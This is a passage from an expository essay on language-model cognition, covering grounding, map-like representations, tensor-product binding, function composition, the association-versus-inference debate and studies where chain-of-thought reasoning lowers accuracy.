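Pavlick first questions whether meaning always requires grounding, or contact with the world. According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning mainly from its role in thought and inference. We understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" though no such baby exists yet. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this theory to reach a similar conclusion, that we can't tell from a model's architecture whether it has meanings. Pavlick adds that even if words need a tie to the world, the tie can be indirect. Her readers have never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can refer to her because they learned the name from someone who has. A language model that learns "red" from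 people who have seen red things might be in the same position.

A critic could reply that Pavlick's readers have met other grandmothers, whereas a text-only model has had no contact with the world. She doesn't claim to have settled this, and says she is deliberately defending what she takes to be the minority view. Her more testable suggestion is to compare the layout of a model's concepts with that of a system that does have contact with the world. If a mapping between them preserves every concept and every relation, then any computation in one has a counterpart in the other, and the lack of grounding would seem to make little difference. The colour and photograph results are steps towards such a mapping, but neither comes close to preserving every concept and relation.

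Even if a text-only model's representations of colours matched human colour space point for point, this would show only that the model had the same information about how colours relate. Anderson's mimicry argument implies that the match would not show whether the model held that information as images or as propositions.

### Why a map-like arrangement is not yet a picture

The plots in Gurnee and Tegmark's paper are recognisably maps of the world, with the continents in their places. But each dot comes from a separate run of the model on a single name, and the researchers put the dots together, so Llama 2 need not have the whole map at any one moment. Someone could similarly draw a map from a card index of cities and their coordinates, though the index isn't itself a map. Kosslyn's subjects, however, were supposed to have the whole island in mind at once.

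The parts of one of these vectors also don't stand for parts of a place. On a real map, the coast of Brittany is part of France's outline, but the probe gives only a single point for France. Similarly, a layout of colour names can record that navy is closer to dark blue than to pink without containing anything blue. In the terms psychologists use for people, such layouts are at best a small part of spatial imagery, and they aren't object imagery.

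Unlike distances in a picture, the distances between activations match real distances only after the probe has picked out two directions from thousands, and even then only approximately. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activations varied most along directions that separated types of place, such as cities and natural landmarks. Two lakes on different continents might therefore have more similar activations overall than a lake and the town on its shore.

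If the model actually uses the two directions, they are analog representations of latitude and longitude, though not pictures. Analog representations can also be curved, as later work on counting has found.

Editing the activations could show whether the model represents the places in a connected layout. If it stores separate statements, changing "Lyon is south of Dijon" to "Lyon is north of Dijon" should leave the others about Lyon unchanged. If it uses a shared layout, the same edit should also put Lyon closer to Paris and farther from Marseille. That result would not show that the model uses a picture, because a model that calculated distances from each place's coordinates would also pass the test.

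## Combining two facts

To work out when the person who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, a model has to combine two facts: John Boyne wrote the book, and Boyne was born in 1971. Propositions suit this kind of task because two of them can share a part, here "John Boyne", that links them. Coordinates are a good way to store where Lyon is, but they are no use for this task.

A model could write out both facts before it answers. Its text would then contain propositions, as most text does, but the activations behind it might not. To study the activations, researchers have the model answer without writing out the facts first. They then check whether its internal representations have parts that can swap places, and whether the model uses them.

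### The marks of a language of thought

In 1975 Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner code built like a language, which philosophers call a language of thought. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) defends this idea with evidence from several branches of psychology, including research on children and animals. It lists six properties of such a code, three of which are especially useful for deciding what to look for in a network.

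First, the code has separate parts. We can delete "blue" from "the blue cup" and leave the rest intact, but a painting of the cup has no blue part that isn't also part of the cup.

Second, roles are independent of what fills them. "Cup" is the same symbol in LEFT-OF(cup, plate) and LEFT-OF(plate, cup), and being on the left is the same role whichever object has it.

The third property, which they call inferential promiscuity, is that a stored fact is available to any inference that needs it. A model that has stored the fact that Boyne wrote the book should be able to use that fact to work out the author's birth year or nationality, or whether two books have the same author.

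The other three properties are a structure of predicates and arguments, logical operators such as "not", and abstract content. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something that often goes along with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. This is a failure of the probes, and the models may still represent truth in some other way.

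People may not have all of these properties either. Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that separate constituents, independent roles and logical operators fit human thought poorly. If he is right, a model could lack them and still think much as we do. The properties indicate whether a system uses a particular format, and a system without them could still be intelligent.

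### How a vector can hold a sentence

An old objection to neural networks is that a list of numbers can't have the structure of a sentence. The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector, adding the vectors for its words, does lose that structure. If "dog" is (1, 2) and "cat" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whether the dog is chasing the cat or the cat is chasing the dog.

In 1990 Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed a general solution, which is to give the roles vectors too. Let the chaser's role be (1, 1) and the role of the animal being chased be (1, −1). To put the dog in the chaser's role, multiply each number in the dog's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a small grid. Do the same for the cat in the other role, then add the two grids:

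```
dog as chaser      cat as chased      dog chases cat
   1   1              3  -3              4  -2
   2   2        +     1  -1        =     3   1
```

If the cat chases the dog, the total changes to 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and −1 in the bottom row, so the order of the words now matters.

To find out who the chaser is, multiply each row of the total by the chaser's role and add up the results:

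- Top row: (4 × 1) + (−2 × 1) = 2
- Bottom row: (3 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 4

Halve both numbers, because the role vector multiplied by itself in this way gives 2, and the result is (1, 2), the dog. The same steps with the other role vector give 6 and 2, which halve to (3, 1), the cat. The method works because the two roles are at right angles. Multiplied together, they give (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0, so the cat's contribution cancels out when we ask for the chaser. The verb would need a role of its own, and therefore longer role vectors, but the arithmetic would be the same. In general, if each filler f has a role r, the vector for the whole sentence is

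S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where ⊗ stands for the multiplication that produces a grid.

The total is (4, −2, 3, 1), which looks like any other set of activations. None of the four numbers stands for the dog, but a simple calculation recovers the dog's vector exactly, and that vector is the same whether the dog chases or is chased. The example refutes the claim that vectors can't carry sentence structure, though a critic might still insist that a real symbol needs its own place in the vector.

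It doesn't show that trained networks store anything this way. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) looked for such sums in recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time. They trained the networks to turn a string of up to six digits into a single vector and then write the string back out. They built imitation vectors from fillers and roles, and fed these to the half of the network that writes the string, without retraining it.

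Imitations of networks that read from left to right worked more than 99 percent of the time when each digit's role was its position counted from both ends, 87 percent when it was the position counted from the left, and 11 percent when it was the position counted from the right. Although nobody had built roles into these networks, they had learned something very close to Smolensky's scheme, because they couldn't repeat a string without recording the order of its digits.

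The evidence for roles was weaker when McCoy and colleagues examined four networks that turned real sentences into vectors, for purposes such as judging whether a film review was positive. In most tests, they could imitate the vectors about as well with a single role for every word as with different roles. Using a single role amounts to adding up the words. Different roles helped somewhat when the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks stored little more than a bag of words, with some incomplete information about structure.

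Those networks are much older than today's language models, which must track word order to predict text well. Millière and Buckner report that transformers score nearly perfectly on tests that put familiar words into new roles, such as using a word as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. Standard transformers failed almost completely on sentences nested more deeply than those in their training data, although later work attributes some of that failure to quirks in how the tests were written.

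### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

To use any fact about two people, a model has to keep track of which property belongs to whom. Researchers call this binding, and they can test whether it depends on roles in a large language model by changing the model's activations.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a text-only model that Meta released in 2024. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". When asked the same about Bob, it should answer "unknown" unless the story says that he can see what Carla does.

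The model could answer the first question through a direct link between "cup" and "coffee". Prakash and colleagues proposed a more roundabout method:

1. The model labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the labels for the person and the container to the position of the drink that goes with them.
3. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink, which is "second".
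4. It then uses that label to fetch the drink itself.

To test the last step, they wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so that the right answer was "tea". They recorded the activations at the final token of this run and pasted them into the original run, one layer at a time. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so the activations evidently contained the drink by that point.

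Pasting activations from layers 34 to 52 made the model consistently answer "beer", which was not the right answer for either story. This makes sense if the pasted activations meant "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story was beer. A direct link between "cup" and "tea" would not explain this answer.

The model also had to combine facts when the story included a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions," which meant Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues took activations from stories in which one person could see the other and pasted them into stories in which nobody could. In early layers, replacing the activations for the sentence about seeing was enough to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. In late layers, replacing those for the question and answer was enough. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer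 changed only when they replaced both. They infer that the model had by then put matching labels in the two places, and that replacing only one broke the match.

These experiments provide better evidence of independent roles than the studies of maps do. The label "second" works the same way whether the drink is coffee or tea, and changing the label changes the answer as predicted. But being second involves much less than being the chaser. The stories were also simple, with two people and two containers, and the researchers analysed only those for which the model answered the question correctly. Smaller models often couldn't do the task. When the stories said who could see whom, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 31 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 92 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model.

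Millière and Buckner describe work from 2023 in which language models marked an entity and its attribute by adding a "binding ID" vector to each. This resembles Smolensky's scheme in using vector arithmetic to record which things belong together, though the two are not quite the same.

### From a film to a year

The stories about Bob and Carla give the model every fact it needs. When the facts come from its training instead, the model has to recall them before it can combine them. It might also have learned the final answer directly, without using the intermediate fact.

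*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied this with 18 two-step tasks. The model receives x and has to produce g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second. In one task, f finds the opposite of a word and g translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, f maps a film to its director and g maps the director to a birth year, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. The prompt contained ten examples of inputs and final answers, and the model had to infer the task from them.

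Models often failed to combine steps they could do separately. Llama 3 3B, a small text-only model from 2024, failed on 20 to 100 percent of the examples where it could do both steps, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, the failure rate was 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39 percent for the largest. Writing out a chain of thought helped some models more than others. GPT-4o failed on 49 percent of these examples, while o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons this way, failed on 18 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced the rate only from 41 to 31 percent.

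These failures are evidence against inferential promiscuity. If a model can name a film's director and give that director's birth year, but can't give the birth year when asked about the director only as the person who made the film, then its facts aren't freely available for inference.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the cases in which Llama 3 3B got the combined answer right. They used the logit lens, a technique that takes the conversion that normally turns a model's last vector into token probabilities and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. They recorded how highly the intermediate answer ranked. On the Spanish task, the English opposite rose in the rankings before the Spanish word did. On the film task, they found no sign of the director at any point, even though the model produced the right year.

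Tasks with similar structures could also differ in how often the intermediate answer appeared. When the model had to add 100 to a number and double the result, the intermediate answer was clear in some examples and missing in others. Across all tasks, 82 percent of examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate answer or almost none. The model's accuracy on a task was only weakly related to how often the trace appeared (r² = 0.22), so a model could do well with or without it.

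The arrangement of the model's vectors predicted the route much better. For some tasks, the same shift moves every input's vector close to the vector for its final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated the best shift for each task from 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the less often an intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65), and the relationship was about as strong in several other models. They suggest that a model may apply a relation in one step if training has given it a good representation of that relation, and work through the intermediate steps only otherwise.

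The correlation may also have another explanation. The answers to the film task are all years, and the vectors for years are probably similar. A single shift could therefore land close to the right answer without distinguishing 1942 from 1952. The main correlation is also based on only twelve tasks, because the model got too few combined answers right on the other six.

The absence of a trace is also weaker evidence than its presence. The logit lens finds information in a form that the model could turn directly into words, and the director might be represented in some other form. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that current methods can miss things, but they report that a second decoding technique gave similar results and that changing the activations supported their conclusions. The model most likely takes both routes. It seems to use a separate constituent when it goes through "authentic"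 to reach "auténtico", but does something more like recalling an association when it goes straight from a film to a year.

### Whether models only associate

Even the longer route might be only association. Hearing "salt" makes many people think of pepper, but they haven't concluded anything about pepper. Similarly, a model might go from "bogus" to "authentic" and then to "auténtico" through two associations, without any inference.

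Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They do not take this to mean that models have no minds, since people's associations are thoughts too. They identify associations by what can change them. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. The smell will keep making them feel sick, even if they learn that somebody had poisoned the fish. They might lose the association if they smell the dish many times without getting sick (extinction) or if the dish is paired with something pleasant (counterconditioning). An inference, by contrast, should respond to reasons.

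Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to ways of changing a model's behaviour. They argue that further training on text resembles extinction. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", it will lose the habit after seeing enough sentences in which another word comes next. Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response. Changing the randomness of a model's output doesn't act on any particular train of thought, so it can't be used to test whether one is associative.

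When a user tells a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the model often corrects itself, which looks like responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a person acts for a reason only if they believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its parameters, which don't change during a conversation, so the model can't have come to believe what the user said. They also consider whether the user's message redirects the model's attention in a rational way. They object that this would be rational only if the attention resulted from an inference, which is the point in dispute.

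Much of the argument depends on that treatment of conversation, because training can change inferences as well as associations. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that other researchers trained to follow chains of assignments in small computer programs, in which one variable takes its value from another. Early in training, it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content, but it later developed a general method that worked for any variables and values it received. Error-driven training, which Gottlieb and colleagues compare to extinction, had produced something that doesn't look like association.

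Their claim about belief seems too narrow. They count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs, and a model could hold a passing judgement in its activations without any change to its parameters. People also act on information they will forget a minute later. When a story adds that Bob can see Carla, Llama-3-70B-Instruct changes its answer from "unknown" to "coffee" without further training. A comparable explanation would have no effect on the person who ate the lutefisk.

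The experiments on activations can also avoid the charge of circularity, because Prakash and colleagues could study how the model got from the question to the answer without first assuming that it was making inferences. They found a process that matched labels regardless of which drinks were involved. This contradicts another claim in Gottlieb and colleagues, who cite a 2023 paper as evidence that transformers don't use variable binding. That may be true of some transformers and some tasks, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with the pasted activations that produced "beer".

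Gottlieb and colleagues could better reply that a process can be more than association without being inference. On one strict definition, which they discuss, an inference has to follow a rule because of the form of its premises, as when someone concludes "the ground is wet" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "it rained". Fetching the second drink depends on structure, but it is closer to looking something up than to applying a rule of logic. Millière and Buckner leave open whether even the network trained on programs meets this definition.

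Language models can also have a general method and fail to follow it. A 2025 study cited by Millière and Buckner looked at syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises, and found that models can form a mechanism for solving them that doesn't depend on what the premises are about. But when a valid conclusion conflicted with what a model had learned about the world, that knowledge could override the mechanism and produce the wrong answer. People make the same kind of mistake, accepting bad arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion.

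## When thinking in words makes answers worse

A model that can't give the birth year of a film's director in one step may succeed if it writes down the director's name first, even though it receives no new information. People can also learn this way. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this "learning by thinking" and describes four forms of it: explaining, comparing, reasoning and simulating.

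Students who explain a text to themselves tend to learn more from it, and people who try to explain how a zip works often find that they don't know. In one study, people who compared two groups of robots were more likely to discover a subtle rule that distinguished the groups. Lombrozo's example of reasoning comes from a language model. A user asks GPT-4 whether 420 is 60 percent of 700. It answers no, then writes out 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrects itself without the user hinting that it was wrong.

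Her example of simulation is working out which way the right gear turns in a row of three interlocking gears when the left one turns clockwise. Most people picture the left gear turning, follow the motion along the row, and find that the right one also turns clockwise. But a person could get the same answer from the rule that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, which means every second gear turns the same way. With a hundred gears, the rule would be much easier. Anderson's problem therefore applies to simulation as well.

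Lombrozo argues that thinking can produce new knowledge because it changes the format of what a person already knows. The same number can be written in Roman or Arabic numerals, but Arabic numerals make it easier to see whether the number is even and allow different methods of calculation. A change of format can also lose something, and she accepts that learning by thinking doesn't always lead to the truth.

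### Why short steps can beat a long one

To explain why chain of thought helps, Lombrozo draws on experiments in which Ben Prystawski and colleagues trained models on data with different statistical structures. Writing out steps helped when the training data came in local clusters, so that only closely related things appeared together.

Most text is probably like this. Pages about *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* name John Boyne, and pages about Boyne give his birth year, but few pages have any reason to connect the book with the year. A model can therefore learn each short link well and the long one badly. If the year depends on the book only through the author, then

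P(year | book) = Σ P(author | book) × P(year | author)

where the sum runs over all possible authors. A model that answers at once has to get the left-hand side right in a single step. A model that writes "John Boyne" first only needs the two probabilities on the right, both of which it has had a chance to learn. If it gets each link right 95 percent of the time, it will give the right year about 90 percent of the time.

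The same arithmetic shows how a chain can make an answer worse. Twenty steps that are each 95 percent reliable will all be right only 36 percent of the time. A long chain needs very reliable steps or a chance to catch mistakes, as GPT-4 did with 420. It also needs the right steps, and for some problems there may be no good way to put those steps into words.

### Three tasks where words do harm

Lombrozo later helped look for such problems. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought, using six tasks on which psychologists had found that deliberating or thinking in words makes people perform worse. The researchers predicted that chain of thought would harm a model's performance only if the model shared the limitation that makes people do worse, and they expected this on three of the tasks.

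The table gives results for the main models, all from 2024. Scores for letter strings and faces are percentages correct. Scores for vehicles are the average number of passes a model needed to learn a list, so lower is better.

| Model | Letter strings, direct | Letter strings, with chain | Faces, direct | Faces, with chain | Vehicles, direct | Vehicles, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
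| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 | n/a | n/a |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The letter strings came from artificial grammars, each a small network of points joined by lettered arrows. Any route from the start to the finish spells a valid string. The model saw 15 valid strings and had to decide whether a new one followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the rest had one letter changed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. People can often do this task without being able to say how. In a 1993 experiment by Marte Fallshore and Jonathan Schooler, people who put their thinking into words did worse, though not every similar study has found this.

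GPT-4o's score fell 23 points on this task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not fall. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 36 points, from 94 percent for GPT-4o answering directly on a sample of 440 problems to 57.7 percent for o1-preview, an OpenAI model with built-in reasoning. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models, but reasoning probably explains most of it, because GPT-4o scored only 62.5 percent with a chain of thought on a sample of the same size.

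The face task comes from a 1990 study by Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler. People watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery and spent 20 minutes on something else. Some then described the robber's face in writing for five minutes. Of these, 38 percent could pick him out from eight similar faces, compared with 64 percent of those who had not described him. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports on later attempts to repeat the study. When people described the face straight after the video, accuracy dropped by an average of only 4 percentage points across 31 laboratories. With the original 20-minute delay, it dropped by 16 points across 22 laboratories. The effect seems real but smaller than it first appeared, and it seems to depend on timing.

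Liu and colleagues showed models a generated photograph of a face and five more faces, one of which belonged to the same person. The faces all matched in race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description in those terms could not identify the right one. All six vision-language models scored lower with a chain of thought. With either prompt, the two models not in the table, both versions of InternVL2, scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, so their results mean little.

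The models' difficulty can't be quite the same as the witnesses', because the witnesses had to remember a face, while the models still had the photograph in their input after writing about it. Writing a description may have led the models to rely on the description instead of the photograph.

In the third task, the model sorted ten vehicles into Class A and Class B, was told after each guess whether it was right, and went through the list up to 15 times. Class A vehicles usually had a cold-climate feature, such as "made in Norway", and Class B vehicles usually had a warm-climate one, such as "used on safaris". Two of the ten broke the pattern, so Class A might include one that "drives in jungles". Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. In a 2013 study by Joseph Williams and colleagues, people who had to explain why vehicles belonged to their classes learned more slowly, because they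 tended to look for a general rule.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually classified the whole list correctly by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the climate rule, even though its input included all the correct answers from earlier passes next to the licence plates. The chain of thought helped on the first pass, when the model had no earlier answers and a general rule was the best guide to a new vehicle.

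### Tasks that harm people but not models

On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues expected that models would not share people's difficulties. In one, a logic task, people became worse at noticing that "If A, then it is always the case that B" contradicts "A, but it is not the case that B" when they first explained how both statements could be true. Most models scored close to chance without a chain of thought, so their scores had little room to fall. With one, GPT-4o rose from 53 to 94 percent on one set of sentences. Liu and colleagues report no negative effects on these tasks, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored about 4 to 8 points lower with a chain of thought on the two largest sets.

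Another task involved choosing a flat. In 2004, Ap Dijksterhuis showed people 48 facts about four flats, each for one second. Those who then deliberated chose worse than those who did an unrelated task instead, plausibly because they could not remember enough facts to weigh them up. Models had every fact in their input throughout. Where one flat was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 81 to 95 percent with a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but this was because it often gave no answer.

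The remaining task bears most directly on imagery. People see two rectangular glasses of different sizes, one containing some water, and decide how full the empty one should be so that both would start to pour at the same angle. Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black found in 1999 that people judge this more accurately when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. They may be using a mental picture of the water or a sense of how it feels to tip a glass. Lombrozo would count either as simulation, but only the first would be visual.

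The problem can also be solved with symbols. If a glass of height H and width w is at least half full, with water up to level h, the water reaches the rim when the glass tilts to an angle θ, where

tan θ = 2(H − h) / w

A glass 4 units high and 2 wide, filled to a height of 3, starts to pour when tilted 45 degrees, because the tangent of the tilt angle is 2(4 − 3)/2 = 1. A glass of the same height but twice as wide starts to pour at the same angle if it is filled to 2. So a chain of thought might have helped a model if it could read the sizes from the drawing and work out the formula.

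Liu and colleagues reasoned that models have no experience of moving things, so they would have no motor simulation for words to disrupt. They tested five vision-language models on 100 of these problems, each with four marks on the empty glass to choose from. The models scored between 35 and 42 percent when they answered directly and between 31 and 40 percent when they used a chain of thought. As the researchers had predicted, none of the differences was statistically significant.

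This is very weak evidence, because the models may not have been able to do the task at all. Their scores look better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but the way the researchers chose the marks makes it possible to guess better than that. They made each of the three wrong marks by adding a random positive or negative amount to the right level. Each wrong mark was therefore about equally likely to be above or below the right one, and the chance that exactly one was above it is 3 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 37.5 percent. A model that always chose the second-highest mark would score about that much without considering the angle. (The true figure would differ slightly, since the researchers rejected marks that were off the glass or too close together.)

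The result can't show whether the models had anything like simulation, because a model that is only guessing will do equally badly with or without words. GPT-5.2's trouble with rotating cubes is better evidence, though still slight, that models struggle with this kind of movement.

Liu and colleagues say their changes to the tasks may also explain why thinking in words did not make the models' answers worse on these three. For instance, Schwartz and Black's subjects drew a line on the glass, while the models chose a letter. The researchers tried many variations, but a different version might still have produced the result seen in humans.

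### Whether the harm comes from words

Worse performance with a chain of thought doesn't show that a model otherwise solves the problem without words, perhaps with something like an image. In the vehicle task, the best method is to find the licence plate in the earlier text and copy the letter that goes with it, which uses only symbols. Yet a chain of thought hurt performance more on this task than on any other, because it led the model to use a worse method, the climate rule.

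Classifying the letter strings doesn't require images either. If V often follows X in the examples and T never does, a model that has learned this can reject XXTJ without finding the grammar. Such patterns may be hard to list in a chain of thought, but they are still statistics about symbols rather than images.

Faces provide the strongest support for the inference. A model that answered directly often found the right face even though the seven listed features could not distinguish it, so it must have used finer information from the images. That information could still be exact measurements, such as the distance between the eyes. It might not even be about the face, because the image generator produced the two matching photographs together and they may have shared other details.

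The harm might also come from the amount of text in a chain of thought, regardless of what the text means. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine sets of problems in which the model sees a few inputs with their outputs and has to produce the output for a new input. Models were right an average of 5.1 percentage points more often when they answered directly than when they wrote a chain of thought first. One possible reason is that the chain puts a long stretch of text between the examples and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models produce irrelevant text before answering, either by reciting Shakespeare's sonnets or by counting down from a number. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer.

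They also moved the models' written reasoning to before the examples, so that it no longer separated the examples from the answer. Scores rose substantially, but not to the level of direct answers. On two of the sets, irrelevant text lowered scores less than real reasoning did, even when the irrelevant text was longer. The distance between the examples and the answer therefore explains some of the loss, and the content of the reasoning explains some of the rest.

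The reasoning that models wrote out was often wrong. They were worse at working out a rule from examples than at applying a rule they were given. On one set of problems in an artificial language, they could both find and apply the rule only 5.3 percent of the time, but they answered 16.7 percent of the problems correctly with a chain of thought. Some of these correct answers must have come after a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that "implicit reasoning", the kind a model does when it answers directly, often produces the right answer despite the model's bad explanation.

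"Implicit" here only means that the model doesn't write out the process. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote nothing down when it matched Bob to his beer, but the labels it used looked more like parts of a proposition than parts of a picture. All the computation in a model's activations is non-verbal in this weak sense, including the computation behind each word of a chain of thought.

Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 on the letter-assembly task, which was supposed to need a mental picture. This is another problem for treating harm from words as a sign of imagery, since by the same logic we might expect help from words to be a sign of its absence. The help, like the harm, could have several causes.

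Reciting a sonnet would be a useful control for the face task as well. If a model did just as badly after reciting a sonnet as after describing the faces, the description could hardly be the cause. Worse performance only after the description would suggest that the words competed with information from the images.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models can hold visual information they can't put into words. The researchers invented 600 people and trained models to draw each one's portrait from their name. The models drew the right eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories, but when asked to describe these features in words from the same name, their accuracy was usually close to chance. This doesn't show that the models stored the information as a picture, because models can also fail to carry a fact from one verbal task to another, as they did with films and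 directors.

### Later reasoning models

Training models to write long chains of thought, as many developers now do, may not make the chains more reliable. Zheng and colleagues tested three such models on three of their problem sets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5 percent). The other two, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7 and 13.5 percent, below all four models that answered directly. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens.

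In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) used a task closer to the original grammar task to compare GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model set to low effort. The models judged letter strings from two artificial grammars and were told after each answer whether it was correct. GPT-4o was generally more accurate. In another experiment, o3-mini rejected nearly all new sentences in an artificial language, including the grammatical ones, apparently because it accepted only exact matches to its examples. But o3-mini was closer than GPT-4o to human adults in forming made-up plurals. After seeing a language in which five of nine nouns took the regular ending "-ka", adults used that ending for 65 percent of new nouns, o3-mini for 76 percent and GPT-4o for 42 percent. Built-in reasoning did not consistently prevent o3-mini from learning a pattern from examples.

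*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss. Models read records of games that included unfamiliar rules and had to work out what the rules were. In the chess version, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90 percent of the ordinary rules. On one of the unusual chess rules, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, scored between 55 and 65 percent, while o3, DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models scored below 25 percent.

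These results provide little evidence about non-verbal processes, because every model had to state the rule in words. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers used a version of R1 with only 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o both took the test and marked the answers.

Jin and colleagues do offer a simple mathematical account of how reasoning goes wrong. Let e be the distance between a model's current belief and the truth. Each step of reasoning changes it to

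e_new = (1 − γα) e_old + γε

where γ is how far the model shifts its belief at each step, α is how well the step is aimed at the real problem, and ε is random error. Suppose that e is 8, γ is 0.5 and there is no random error. With perfectly aimed steps (α = 1), e falls to 4 and then to 2. With misleading steps (α = −0.5), it rises to 10 and then to 12.5. A model stuck on the climate rule would resemble the second case.

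From this account, Jin and colleagues derive a single best length for a chain of thought, beyond which more reasoning increases the expected error. That can happen, but the equation alone doesn't guarantee it. If the steps are independent, equally well aimed on average and equally noisy, the expected squared error either falls towards a limit or keeps rising. It falls and then rises only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that errors come from limits on what a model can attend to as well as from the difficulty of each step, which is one reason later steps might be worse.

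Comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off avoids some of the problems with comparing different models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with models including Claude Opus 4.1 to test whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general, as the grammar results might suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 had to pair words about careers or families with names such as Ben or Julia, and did similar tests for other stereotypes. Its bias score, on which 1 is fully stereotyped and 0 is neutral, fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning. But reasoning did not similarly reduce non-social associations, such as the negative connotation that "cause" has picked up from phrases like "cause damage". A general weakening of associations should have affected both. Training against social prejudice may explain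 the difference, since it would train a model to reconsider stereotypes but not the connotation of "cause".

In newer models, reasoning has raised some scores and lowered others. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning and almost nothing on reading comprehension. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests whether models meet requirements that users leave unstated, more reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.5.

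*BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped models with questions about what people mean in social situations but made their answers worse on questions that invite mistakes about everyday physics. The physics result resembles the one with the tilting glasses, where people did better by imagining movement than by using words. But the paper's explanation is that a model's first answer is sometimes right, and further reasoning gives the model more chances to abandon it. That could happen whether the first answer came from a simulation or a remembered fact.

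*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers when models had to work out what other people believe. The length may not have caused the errors, since hard questions can lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. But limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused some of the errors.

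## Counting and adding: what the network does and what the model says it did

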